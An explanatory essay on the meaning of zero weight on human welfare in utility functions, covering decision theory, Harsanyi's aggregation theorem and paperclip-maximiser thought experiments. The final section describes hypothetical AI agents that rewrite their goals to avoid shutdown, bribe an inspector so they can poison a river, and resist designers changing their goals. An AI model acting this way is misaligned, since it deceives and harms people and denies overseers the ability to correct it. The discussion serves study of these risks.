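# What "zero weight on human welfare" means in a formal utility function

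## What a utility function fixes and what it leaves open

In decision theory, a utility function assigns each outcome a number, so that an agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. Economists use such functions to model shoppers and investors, and people who write about advanced AI use them to model a machine with a goal. In discussions of AI, people sometimes say that "the AI values humanity at zero". This is ambiguous as a description of the machine's utility function, and its possible meanings describe very different machines.

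Someone who says an AI places zero weight on human welfare may mean that it would not give up anything, however small, to improve people's lives, or that its goal does not involve people at all. The zero might also refer to the level of human welfare, since an AI that cares a great deal about people can still face a future in which their welfare is at the zero point of whatever scale measures it. Some speakers probably just picture the number 0 written next to "humanity" in a list of values. This last reading is the most natural but has the least content, for reasons that depend on where the numbers come from.

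### From preferences to numbers

Defining a utility function requires a set of outcomes and an agent that compares them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines outcomes as the objects of an agent's non-instrumental preferences, and acts as the objects of its instrumental ones. For example, someone who packs an umbrella because she wants to stay dry ranks the act of packing it by the outcomes it may lead to.

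An agent prefers A to B when it finds A at least as good as B but does not find B at least as good as A. It is indifferent between them when it finds each at least as good as the other. Indifference is therefore a relation between two outcomes, so "the AI is indifferent to humanity" is incomplete until someone specifies which outcomes to compare. The usual reading is that the AI is indifferent between any two outcomes that differ only in how well people's lives go.

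If the agent always knew which outcome each choice would bring, any numbers in the right order would do. Under uncertainty, the order is not enough. In the umbrella example, the chance of rain is 60 percent. Suppose staying dry without an umbrella has utility 10, staying dry with one has 5, and getting wet has 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the agent should leave it. The size of the gaps between the utilities therefore matters as well as their order.

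Lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities, provide a way to measure the gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She is offered a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities, and the odds are varied until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so it gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

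The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed this method in 1926. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern turned it into a theorem in the 1940s. The theorem rests on four axioms about an agent's preferences over lotteries. Under completeness, the agent can compare any two options. Under transitivity, if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it also finds C at least as good as A. Under continuity, if the agent ranks three options, it finds some lottery over the best and the worst exactly as good as the middle one. Under independence, if the agent finds B at least as good as A, it also finds a given chance of B at least as good as the same chance of A, provided the rest of the lottery is the same.

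Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if, for some utility function, it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The construction generalises the traveller's case. The worst outcome gets utility 0 and the best gets 1. By continuity, each outcome in between matches some lottery over those two extremes, and the outcome's utility is the chance of getting the best outcome in that lottery. Independence then lets us replace every outcome in a complicated gamble with its matching lottery, which reduces the gamble to a single overall chance of getting the best outcome instead of the worst. The agent prefers the gamble where that chance is higher.

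People do not always satisfy the axioms. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, many people prefer a guaranteed 2,400 dollars to a gamble with a 33 percent chance of 2,500 dollars, a 66 percent chance of 2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33 percent chance of 2,500 dollars to a 34 percent chance of 2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66 percent chance of 2,400 dollars removed from both options, so the pair of preferences violates independence, and no utility function over the money prizes represents it. Whether that counts against the people or the axiom is still disputed. For the question of zero weight, we can consider only agents that satisfy the axioms, because the phrase "its utility function" refers to something only for those agents.

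The theorem's four axioms constrain how an agent's preferences fit together but leave their content open. An agent can satisfy all four whether it wants people to flourish, wants them to suffer, or wants only to count blades of grass. The theorem also shows only that such an agent *can be represented* as maximising expected utility. Several philosophers, including Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda, have pointed out that this does not show that the agent really has a utility function, because other representations fit the same preferences. A utility function is primarily a description of what an agent prefers, and it need not be stored anywhere inside the machine.

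### Changing the scale

The traveller's utilities were 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. We could equally have set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, which would have put Bangkok at 4. The rule u' = 4u + 1 turns the old numbers into the new ones, and both sets represent the same preferences.

A positive affine transformation replaces a utility function U with aU + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number. It cannot alter a choice, because the expected value of aU + b is a times the expected value of U, plus b, so whichever lottery had the higher expected value still does. Conversely, any two utility functions whose expected values represent the same preferences are related by a positive affine transformation. This is what decision theorists mean when they call utility unique up to a positive affine transformation.

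A utility function, like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, has an arbitrary zero and unit. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, you multiply by 1.8 and add 32, so water freezes at 0 on one scale and 32 on the other. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. But the step from 10°C to 20°C equals the step from 20°C to 30°C on both scales. Length, by contrast, has a fixed zero. Converting inches to centimetres changes only the unit, so a length of zero means the same thing in both.

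A small example shows what that does to zeros. Let x be the amount of something an agent wants, such as electricity generated, and let w be human welfare, a single number for how well people's lives go. The agent cares about both equally, so its utility is U = x + w. The last column gives the transformed utility, U' = 2U + 30.

| Outcome | x | w | U = x + w | U' = 2U + 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
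| B | 20 | 0 | 20 | 70 |
| C | 10 | −10 | 0 | 30 |
| D | 0 | −10 | −10 | 10 |

The ranking is the same in both columns, with A and B tied at the top, then C, then D. No change of scale can create or remove indifference between two outcomes. Ratios of differences also stay the same. The gap between A and C is twice the gap between C and D in both columns (20 against 10, then 40 against 20). The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that this makes such utility a cardinal quantity and more than a ranking. The ratio also affects behaviour. Under either column, the agent is indifferent between C for certain and a lottery with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of D.

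The transformation does not preserve utility levels. Outcome D goes from −10 to 10, so a negative utility does not mean that an outcome is bad. Ratios of levels are also meaningless, since A has seven times the utility of D in the last column and minus two times in the column before it. The zero point is arbitrary too. C has utility 0 in one column and 30 in the next, and subtracting 20 from every entry in U would instead give A and B utility 0. A suitable choice of b can give any outcome utility 0.

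An outcome's utility of zero therefore has no meaning until someone chooses a scale, including a reference point for zero. Richard Jeffrey, whose version of the theory assigns utilities to propositions, gave zero to a proposition that is bound to be true, so that positive numbers mark good news and negative numbers bad news. One could also give zero to the world as it is today, and the agent would then consider any outcome with zero utility exactly as good as today's world.

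A *difference* of zero keeps its meaning on every scale, because if U gives two outcomes the same number, so does aU + b. Suppose an AI's utility function gives 0 to a future in which people thrive and −50 to an otherwise identical future in which they are miserable. That AI prefers that the people thrive, even though it gives that future a zero. An AI that gives 1,000 to both futures is indifferent between them, even though the number is high.

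We cannot compare the AI's zero with a human's hundred from their preferences alone, because each agent's utility function has its own arbitrary zero and unit. Even two people with identical preferences over every lottery could differ enormously in how much is at stake for them, and we could not tell from those preferences. A claim that "we value humanity at a hundred and the AI values it at zero" therefore needs a further assumption to link the two scales.

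### Where a zero can sit

The agent in the table gave equal importance to x and w. A more general form is

U = x + kw

where k is the weight, or coefficient, on human welfare. With k = 1 the formula gives the table's agent. With k = 0.01 the agent would accept a loss of 100 units of welfare for one extra unit of electricity, or would at least be indifferent to the trade. With a negative k it would prefer people to be worse off. "Zero weight on human welfare" can now mean three things:

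- k = 0: the agent is indifferent between any two outcomes that differ only in human welfare.
- w is not an argument of U: human welfare is not among the things the utility function takes as inputs.
- w = 0: welfare stands at the zero level of its own scale, whatever weight the agent gives it.

Some of these are already distinct in the table. In outcome B welfare is zero, yet the agent cares about welfare and B is one of its two favourite outcomes. In outcome C utility is zero while welfare is −10. Rescaling U does not change the w column, and although it can double k, a k of zero stays zero.

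The welfare scale is separate and has its own zero, often the level of a neutral life, one that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. Using each person's own von Neumann–Morgenstern utility as w is contested, because people disagree about whether it measures how well the person's life goes. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised this objection to John Harsanyi, who had used such utilities to argue for utilitarianism. They accepted that utility and well-being might rank a person's prospects in the same order, but objected that nothing in the theorem makes differences in utility match differences in well-being. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning that the theorem could fail to capture. On either view, U represents what the agent prefers and w measures something about people.

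The marginal weight on welfare is the rate at which utility changes with welfare at a given point, with all else held fixed. In U = x + kw, it is k at every level of welfare w. In U = x + 10√w, it is 5 when w is 1 and 0.5 when w is 100. An agent that barely responds to a small change in welfare at one level may therefore respond strongly at another. Daniel Bernoulli made the same observation about money in 1738. A rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 when a pauper may not, because a ducat matters less to someone who has many.

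The weight k also covers only final value, which is one of the ways welfare can matter to an agent. Something has final value for an agent when the agent values it in itself, and instrumental value when it matters only through its effect on what the agent values finally. Final value is also commonly called "terminal value", as in the EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value*. Philosophers often say "intrinsic" where "final" would be clearer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) cites Christine Korsgaard's argument that the opposite of "instrumental" is "final", and that "intrinsic" concerns whether a thing's value comes from its own internal properties. Much of that literature also asks what is *really* good, morally speaking, whereas a utility function records only what the agent values. An agent can place zero final value on something of the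 greatest moral importance.

When k = 0, human welfare has no final value for the agent, but it can still have large instrumental value, positive or negative. If healthy engineers keep the power stations running, the agent has a reason to keep the engineers healthy, because that raises x. But the agent has a reason to let people's homes go cold if x counts only the electricity left over after heating them.

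## A social planner who gives one person a weight of zero

Economists who study collective decisions often imagine a social planner, someone who ranks the options on behalf of everybody. Each person has a utility function, and the planner's own utility function W combines them. For three people it could be

W = b₁U₁ + b₂U₂ + b₃U₃ + c

where U₁, U₂ and U₃ are the people's utilities, b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the weights on them, and c is a constant. If b₃ = 0, person 3 has a zero coefficient, and the planner is indifferent between any two options that differ only in U₃. The formula U = x + kw had one weight for all of humanity. Here each person has a separate weight, so the planner can ignore one person and care about the others.

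### Why a planner would add utilities up

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that under certain conditions a planner has to use a formula of this kind. He assumed that the planner's and every person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. He also assumed Pareto indifference, which means that if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner. Then, whichever von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions we use for the people and the planner, W equals a weighted sum of the people's utilities plus a constant, for some choice of weights and constant.

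Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with two people, Ann and Bob, who are about to receive fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so on each person's scale a banana has utility 1 and a coconut has 0. Suppose an apple has utility 0.6 for Ann, a strawberry has utility 0.3 for Bob, and the planner gives utility 0 to the outcome in which both get coconuts. There are two lotteries, each decided by a coin toss. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

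Ann is indifferent between the two lotteries because both give her an even chance of an apple or a coconut. Bob is indifferent too, because both give him an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. By Pareto indifference the planner is also indifferent, so the two lotteries have the same expected W. Her utility for giving Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry therefore equals her utility for giving Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, plus her utility for giving Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry.

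To find the weights, suppose Bob gets a coconut whatever happens. Ann's weight, b_A, is the planner's utility for giving her a banana. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60 percent chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), so the planner is too, and the planner's utility for giving her an apple is 0.6b_A. Similarly, Bob's weight, b_B, is the planner's utility for giving him a banana while Ann gets a coconut. Giving Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry then has W = 0.6b_A + 0.3b_B.

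This argument does not require the weights to be positive. A planner who does not care whether Ann gets a banana or a coconut has b_A = 0, and one who would rather Ann got the coconut has a negative b_A. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin count the lack of a sign restriction as one of the problems with using the theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Stronger Pareto conditions restrict the signs, as Nascimento (2026) explains in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*.

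| Condition | What it requires of the planner | Possible weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner | Positive, zero or negative |
| Semistrong Pareto | If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the planner | Positive or zero |
| Strong Pareto | The same, and if someone also strictly prefers the first lottery, so does the planner | Positive |

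Harsanyi used the indifference version in 1955 and suggested the strong one in a footnote. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies the theorem to AI agents that serve several people or objectives, and chooses the weaker version, Pareto indifference, to allow negative weights. If everyone except a sociopath is indifferent between two outcomes, Pitis wants to allow the agent to prefer the one the sociopath likes less. A separate condition rules out weights of exactly zero by requiring that, for each person, some change in that person's preferences would change the agent's.

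The theorem's conclusion depends on its assumptions. Pitis notes that everyone, including the planner, has to assign the same probabilities to events. Others doubt that a planner should satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms at all. Suppose one dose of medicine could go to either of two people and would do each the same good. A planner with equal weights is indifferent between giving it to person 1 and tossing a coin, but many people think the coin toss is fairer. The economist Peter Diamond raised this kind of objection in 1967.

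### The weights (1, 1, 0)

A planner who gives persons 1, 2 and 3 weights of 1, 1 and 0 has the welfare function W = U₁ + U₂. The last column of the table shows W after a positive affine transformation.

| Option | U₁ | U₂ | U₃ | W = U₁ + U₂ | W' = 4W + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 43 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 43 |
| C | 6 | 5 | −100 | 11 | 47 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 100 | 9 | 39 |

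The planner likes C best, is indifferent between A and B, and likes D least. She has nothing against person 3, whereas a planner with weights (1, 1, −0.5) would prefer A to B because person 3 does worse in A. But the zero-weight planner still chooses C over B, even though person 3 loses 109 units of utility and person 1 gains only one.

The planner violates Strong Pareto because B is better than A for person 3 and no worse for anyone else, yet she assigns both a utility of 10. This is the smallest possible violation. Nascimento studies planners who satisfy the Pareto conditions only approximately. In the approximate version of Strong Pareto, when B is better for someone and worse for nobody, the planner's utility for B must exceed her utility for A minus some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01 this planner passes, because 10 is more than 9.99, and she would pass with any tolerance above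 zero. Strong Pareto therefore rules out zero weights only when it is exact. The weighted-sum form still holds approximately when the Pareto condition is relaxed. If the planner violates Semistrong Pareto by at most 2 units of W, for instance, Nascimento proves that W is always within 1 of some weighted sum without negative weights.

Changing the scale of W leaves the zero weight at zero, as it did for k. Written out, W' is 4U₁ + 4U₂ + 0 × U₃ + 3. Any other positive affine transformation also multiplies every weight by the same positive number.

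Each person's utility also has an arbitrary unit. Suppose another planner has weights (1, 1, 2), and we measure person 3's utility in units a tenth of the size, so that 9 becomes 90. To keep the planner's ranking the same, we have to divide person 3's weight by 10, which gives (1, 1, 0.2). Person 3 seemed to count twice as much as person 1 and now seems to count a fifth as much, although the planner would make the same choices. In general, if we multiply U₃ by a positive number m, we have to divide b₃ by m, so a weight of zero stays zero whatever unit we choose.

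Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, explain that if people's utilities are in different units, each weight needs a unit too, the inverse of the unit for that person's utility. A weight is in this way like a price. A price of 3 means little until we know whether it is in dollars or yen, and per gram or per tonne, but something free is free in every currency and at every quantity. Similarly, zero is the only weight whose size we know without choosing units. The sign of a weight is also the same in any units, so we can always tell whether the planner is for person 3, against her or indifferent.

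Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that we can build positive weights into people's utility scales, which turns the weighted sum into an unweighted one. For example, doubling the numbers for U₃ changes the weights (1, 1, 2) into (1, 1, 1). This does not work for (1, 1, 0), because no rescaling of person 3's utility will give her a weight of 1.

A statement such as "the planner gives everyone equal weight" therefore needs a rule for setting the scales. Karni and Weymark give each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. They then require impartiality, which means the planner must be indifferent between two lotteries if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength on these scales and everyone else is indifferent. Added to Harsanyi's conditions with Strong Pareto, this makes all the weights equal. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that choosing these scales is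 a normative judgment. d'Aspremont and Mongin get equal weights from anonymity, which requires that swapping people's utilities makes no difference. The planner with weights (1, 1, 0) violates anonymity because she gives (5, 5, 1) a utility of 10 and (1, 5, 5) a utility of 6.

### Do the weights apply to well-being?

If people's utilities measured their well-being, Harsanyi's formula would be a form of utilitarianism. Weymark's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* describes Harsanyi's rules as "weighted utilitarian". Sen denied that the theorem has much to do with utilitarianism, arguing that differences in utility need not match differences in well-being. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes his complaint that the theorem yields "only linearity".

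Suppose person 1's well-being w₁ is measured on its own scale and U₁ = √w₁. A rise in w₁ from 0 to 4 adds 2 to U₁, and so does a rise from 4 to 16. A planner who gives U₁ a weight of 1 treats the two changes as equally important, even though the second raises well-being three times as much, because she adds up utilities rather than well-being.

Weymark's version of the objection concerns the choice of utility numbers. Preferences over lotteries are only an ordering, which any increasing function of expected utility represents equally well. For instance, we could describe the first two people by V₁ = U₁³ and V₂ = U₂³. The planner who maximised U₁ + U₂ would still rank the options as before, but she would now be maximising ∛V₁ + ∛V₂, which is not a weighted sum of V₁ and V₂.

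Fleurbaey and Mongin try to answer Sen from his own premises. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks risk-free outcomes by total well-being, and assume that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. By Harsanyi's theorem, the utilitarian's ranking must then also follow a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. They prove that, when people's well-being can vary independently, both descriptions fit only if each person's well-being is a positive affine transformation of that person's utility. The relation U₁ = √w₁ would then be impossible, and any planner who meets Harsanyi's conditions would be maximising a weighted sum of well-being.

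Greaves thinks this concedes too much to Sen, because it still assumes that well-being had a definite numerical scale before decision theory provided one. She compares the question to asking whether a cubic package twice as big as another needs a doorway twice as wide. People can say which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the edge, face area or volume, and the answer is yes only if it means twice the edge. On her view, "twice as large a gain in well-being" had no settled meaning either, so Harsanyi was free to define it using von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. She considers a rival scale that counts the steps between levels of happiness, but sees no reason to expect that count to match how much a change matters to someone.

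Greaves calls her case for this reading inconclusive, and it concerns only the scale for a single person. She accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a *weighted* utilitarianism, so her reply does not determine how large one person's weight should be relative to another's. A weight of zero avoids both problems. If W does not depend on U₃, it does not depend on any function of U₃, such as its square or square root. So as long as U₃ ranks outcomes by how good they are for person 3, the planner with weights (1, 1, 0) gives person 3's well-being no weight, however we measure it.

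### When the weights are not unique

So far, the welfare of persons 1, 2 and 3 could vary independently. Suppose instead that person 3 is the grandmother of the other two and cares only about how they fare, so that U₃ = U₁ + U₂ in every option. If the options are (1, 4, 5), (3, 1, 4) and (2, 6, 8), the weights (1, 1, 0) give W values of 5, 4 and 8. The weights (0, 0, 1), (½, ½, ½) and (2, 2, −1) all give the same three values.

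The same planner can thus have one formula that gives the grandmother a weight of 0 and another that gives her a weight of 1. The planner ranks every option exactly as the grandmother does, so the zero does not mean that the planner disregards her wishes. Fleurbaey and Mongin use a case like this to show that even Strong Pareto does not make every possible set of weights positive. It guarantees only that at least one set is all positive, such as (½, ½, ½) here.

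A condition called Independent Prospects removes the ambiguity. As d'Aspremont and Mongin explain, it requires that for each person there are two lotteries such that this person prefers one and everyone else is indifferent. Options A and B in the planner's table are such a pair for person 3. When the condition holds, the weights are unique once we have chosen the utility scales. No such pair exists for the grandmother, because her utility cannot change unless a grandchild's does. So before we conclude from a formula that someone counts for nothing, we need to know whether that person's utility can change while everyone else's stays the same.

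### Ties

The planner with weights (1, 1, 0) is indifferent between option A, (5, 5, 1), and option B, (5, 5, 9). She may pick A, even though B would help person 3 without making anyone worse off. Her utility function does not determine how she breaks the tie. She could toss a coin, take the first option on the list, or habitually choose whatever suits person 3. All of these are compatible with a zero weight, so even if she always chooses B over A, that does not show that she gives person 3 a positive weight.

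The planner could instead adopt a firm rule of maximising U₁ + U₂ and using U₃ only to break ties. If she really prefers B to A for this reason, her preferences satisfy Strong Pareto but violate continuity, so no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function represents them. She ranks C above B and B above A. Continuity requires some lottery over C and A that is exactly as good as B. But any chance of C, however small, raises the expected value of U₁ + U₂ above 10 and makes the lottery better than B, while A for certain is worse than B. Within expected utility theory, then, either person 3 has some weight that can compete with the others', or person 3 is protected only by the way the planner happens to break ties.

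Exact ties are probably rare, since most real decisions affect several people at once. In the planner's table, option C is a bigger threat to person 3 than an unlucky coin toss between A and B.

### Zero at one point and zero everywhere

The marginal weight on welfare can be zero at some levels of welfare and positive at others. An example is U = x + min(w, 10), where min(w, 10) is the smaller of w and 10. When w is 12, its marginal weight is zero, and neither a rise to 15 nor a fall to 11 affects the agent's utility. But a fall from 12 to 4 lowers utility by 6, and below 10 each unit of welfare adds as much utility as a unit of x. Someone who tested this agent only with small changes to the welfare of people already doing well would wrongly conclude that it was indifferent to them.

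The marginal weight on welfare can also be zero at one level without a cap. If U = x − (w − 10)², it is zero when w is exactly 10, the agent's preferred level. A fall from there to 9 lowers utility by 1, and a fall to 5 lowers it by 25. A zero coefficient makes the marginal weight zero at every level, but we can't infer the weight at other levels from a zero at one level unless we know the shape of the function.

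If a planner meets Harsanyi's conditions, the social welfare function W is linear in each person's utility, so the planner cannot cap how much anyone's utility counts. Suppose a planner uses W = U₁ + U₂ + min(U₃, 10) and compares two prospects in which U₁ and U₂ are always 5. In the first, U₃ is 12 for certain. In the second, U₃ is 4 or 20 with equal chances. Person 3's expected utility is 12 in both, so all three people are indifferent. But the capped term is 10 in the first prospect and averages 7 in the second, so the planner prefers the first, which violates Pareto indifference. Linearity also means that if a person's marginal weight is zero at one level of utility, it is zero at every level.

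### Weights that depend on the options

Decision analysts, who help organisations choose between options that differ in several respects, use "weight" in another sense. A common method rescales each attribute so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. An attribute's weight is then the value of going from its worst level to its best. Suppose a council values each possible route for a road at V = s + 2w, where s is the money saved, in millions of dollars, and w is the welfare of the people who live nearby. If savings range from 0 to 20 and welfare from 0 to 10, going from worst to best on either attribute adds 20 to V, so the two weights are equal. The table shows the weights, scaled to add up to 1, when the routes differ less in welfare.

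| Range of savings | Range of welfare | Weight on savings | Weight on welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 0 to 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 to 20 | 4 to 5 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0 to 20 | 5 in every option | 1 | 0 |

The council cares equally about the residents in every row, since a unit of their welfare is always worth 2 million dollars to it. The weight is zero in the last row only because all the routes are equally good for the residents. If someone proposed a route through a playground, the weight would become positive again without any change in the council's values.

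People adjust their weights to the range less than the theory requires. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments that compared three ways of asking for weights. The range had no effect when participants rated each attribute's importance directly. It did affect their answers, but too little, when they judged the value of swings from worst to best or said how much of one attribute they would trade for another. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* found the same problem with two other procedures, though the shortfall was smaller when the researchers inferred the weights by regression than when they asked for ratios directly.

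If the council kept equal weights when the range of welfare shrank to between 4 and 5, it would value one unit of welfare at 20 million dollars, ten times what it thinks a unit is worth. The experiments also give a reason to be careful in interpreting what people say about their values. Someone who rates the residents' welfare as "not important" without considering how much it could change may still give it a nonzero coefficient, and may object strongly if a route threatens to make the residents much worse off.

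## A paperclip maximiser whose goal never mentions people

The imaginary paperclip maximiser is the best-known AI whose goal leaves people out. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses it to argue that an artificial mind could want something very different from what humans want. Even an alien would probably have evolved, so we might expect it to care about food, injury or its offspring. An AI might care about none of these for their own sake, and its only final goal could be to make as many paperclips as possible, or to count the grains of sand on Boracay. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe a paperclip maximiser whose utility rises with the number of paperclips in existence and depends on nothing else.

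We can write the maximiser's utility function as U = n, where n is the number of paperclips. The formula for the social planner with weights (1, 1, 0) included person 3's utility, multiplied by zero, but this one omits human welfare, w. A programmer could instead have written U = n + 0 × w. Whether that makes a difference depends on how much detail the description of an outcome includes.

### Two formulas for one ranking

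Suppose an outcome is a complete description of the world, including every paperclip and every person. Each outcome then determines both the number of paperclips, n, and human welfare, w. Because 0 × w is always zero, U = n + 0 × w gives every outcome the same utility as U = n, and every lottery the same expected utility. Under either formula, the agent is indifferent between any two outcomes with the same number of paperclips, however the people in them fare. Mathematicians would call the two formulas the same function, because a function is a pairing of inputs with outputs and does not depend on how it is written.

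If an outcome is described only by its number of paperclips, n, then U = n is still defined, but U = n + 0 × w is not, because human welfare, w, has no value. A machine that actually computes the longer formula must estimate human welfare, and so must represent people in some way, while a machine that computes only n may or may not represent them.

### People in the agent's model

To choose an action, an agent needs a utility function and a model of the world that predicts what each action would lead to. People can take up much of that model even if the goal never mentions them. Miller and colleagues describe a hypothetical paperclip maximiser that works out that its programmers will probably turn it off. It considers promising to give weight to their welfare, but expects them to realise that it would break the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its own utility function to give their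 desires as much weight as paperclips, because it expects to make more paperclips that way. It could not plan any of this without a detailed model of people.

Two agents with the same utility function, U = n, can act differently if only one of them has people in its model. For example, a factory makes 1,000 paperclips if it dumps its waste in a river and 900 if it filters the waste. Dumping carries a 40 percent risk that the townspeople fall ill, discover the cause and close the factory before it makes anything. The agent with people in its model expects 0.6 × 1,000 = 600 paperclips from dumping, so it filters. The other agent cannot foresee the illness or the closure, so it expects 1,000 paperclips and dumps.

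So far, the townspeople are better off with the agent that models them. But suppose that agent could also bribe an inspector, which would reduce output to 980 paperclips and the risk of closure to 1 percent. Dumping with a bribe is then worth about 970 paperclips, so the agent poisons the river after all. Because it models people, the agent at first had a reason to avoid harming them, but it can also think of bribing those who might have stopped it, which an agent with no people in its model would never do.

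### Adding people to the goal

A designer who finds 0 × w in the code can give human welfare some weight by changing the zero to 0.5. This is easy only because someone has already defined w, which meant deciding who counts as a person and what makes a life go well, and working out how the machine should estimate it. With U = n, the designer has to do all of that first, and it is probably most of the work.

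Economists draw a similar line when they study agents who become aware of new possibilities. They call an event null for an agent if the agent does not care what its options would yield in that event, usually because it gives the event zero probability. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø distinguish discovering a new consequence or act, which expands the agent's universe, from discovering a new link between known acts and consequences, which may only require the agent to take a previously null event seriously. Changing a zero coefficient resembles this smaller revision, since the variable is already in the utility function.

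Bostrom argues that an agent usually has an instrumental reason to keep its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. A paperclip maximiser would expect fewer paperclips if its designers gave welfare a positive weight, so it would have a reason to resist the change. This holds whether its original utility function multiplied welfare by zero or left it out. Bostrom also describes exceptions. For example, an agent has a reason to discard part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of memory to store relative to the chance that it will ever matter. A term with a zero coefficient never affects the agent's choices, so an agent that could edit its own code might delete the term to save memory. Welfare would then be absent from the function instead of having a zero coefficient.

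### No preference and indifference

Suppose the only outcomes an agent can represent are numbers of paperclips. Its outcomes then include neither "1,000 paperclips and a healthy town" nor "1,000 paperclips and a sick town". The agent cannot compare the two, so it neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. It can still satisfy the completeness axiom, which covers only the outcomes in the agent's own set. An observer who calls the agent indifferent between the two towns is using a more detailed set of outcomes than the agent has.

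The economics of unawareness can distinguish these cases. In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2019) describes unaware decision makers as unable to conceive of or articulate the contingencies they are unaware of. In *Preference-Based Unawareness*, Schipper (2013) models this with several sets of possible states, some described in a richer vocabulary than others. Each state in a rich set specifies whether the river is poisoned, while the vocabulary of a poor set has no way to describe the matter. Someone who is merely uncertain about the river can express both possibilities but does not know which is true.

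Schipper shows that the difference would appear in an agent's choices between bets. A person who is certain that the river is clean does not care what a bet pays if the river is poisoned, but cares very much what the bet pays if the river is clean. For an agent unaware of the matter, both events are null, so neither payment affects its choices. Schipper compares this with someone who buys a firm without reading the small print and so overlooks some of its liabilities.

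The same test separates an unaware paperclip maximiser from one that knows about people and gives them no weight. If the bets pay in paperclips, the agent that knows about people will study the river and bet on whichever result it thinks more likely, even though it is indifferent to the townspeople's health. A single choice might not reveal the difference between the agents, since Schipper assumes that even unaware agents can rank any two bets, and both agents might treat a particular pair as equally good. An observer would need to vary the bets' payoffs for a poisoned river and for a clean one.

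Preferences can also change as an agent becomes aware of more. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) describes a theory in which an agent's ranking of its options depends on its level of awareness. Karni and Vierø (2016) model agents who expect to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine, and who assign a utility to them in advance. A designer could similarly give the paperclip maximiser a default utility for anything unfamiliar. If U = n, a default of zero would not be neutral, because the agent would rank any outcome with an unfamiliar feature equal to a world without paperclips. With a default of a million, it would seek out unfamiliar things whenever it expected to make fewer than a million paperclips otherwise.

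### When the agent replaces its model

A paperclip maximiser that starts without people in its model may later add them. If its factory keeps closing for reasons it cannot explain, a capable agent will look for a better model, and that model will contain people. The agent then needs a utility for outcomes that its goal did not cover.

De Blanc (2011) discusses the general problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains and which states the world can be in. If the agent's goal refers to things in its ontology, and the agent adopts a new ontology, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. In one of his examples, an agent must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of moving atoms. When the agent switches to a quantum model in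 which atoms are not fundamental, it is no longer obvious how it should evaluate a state.

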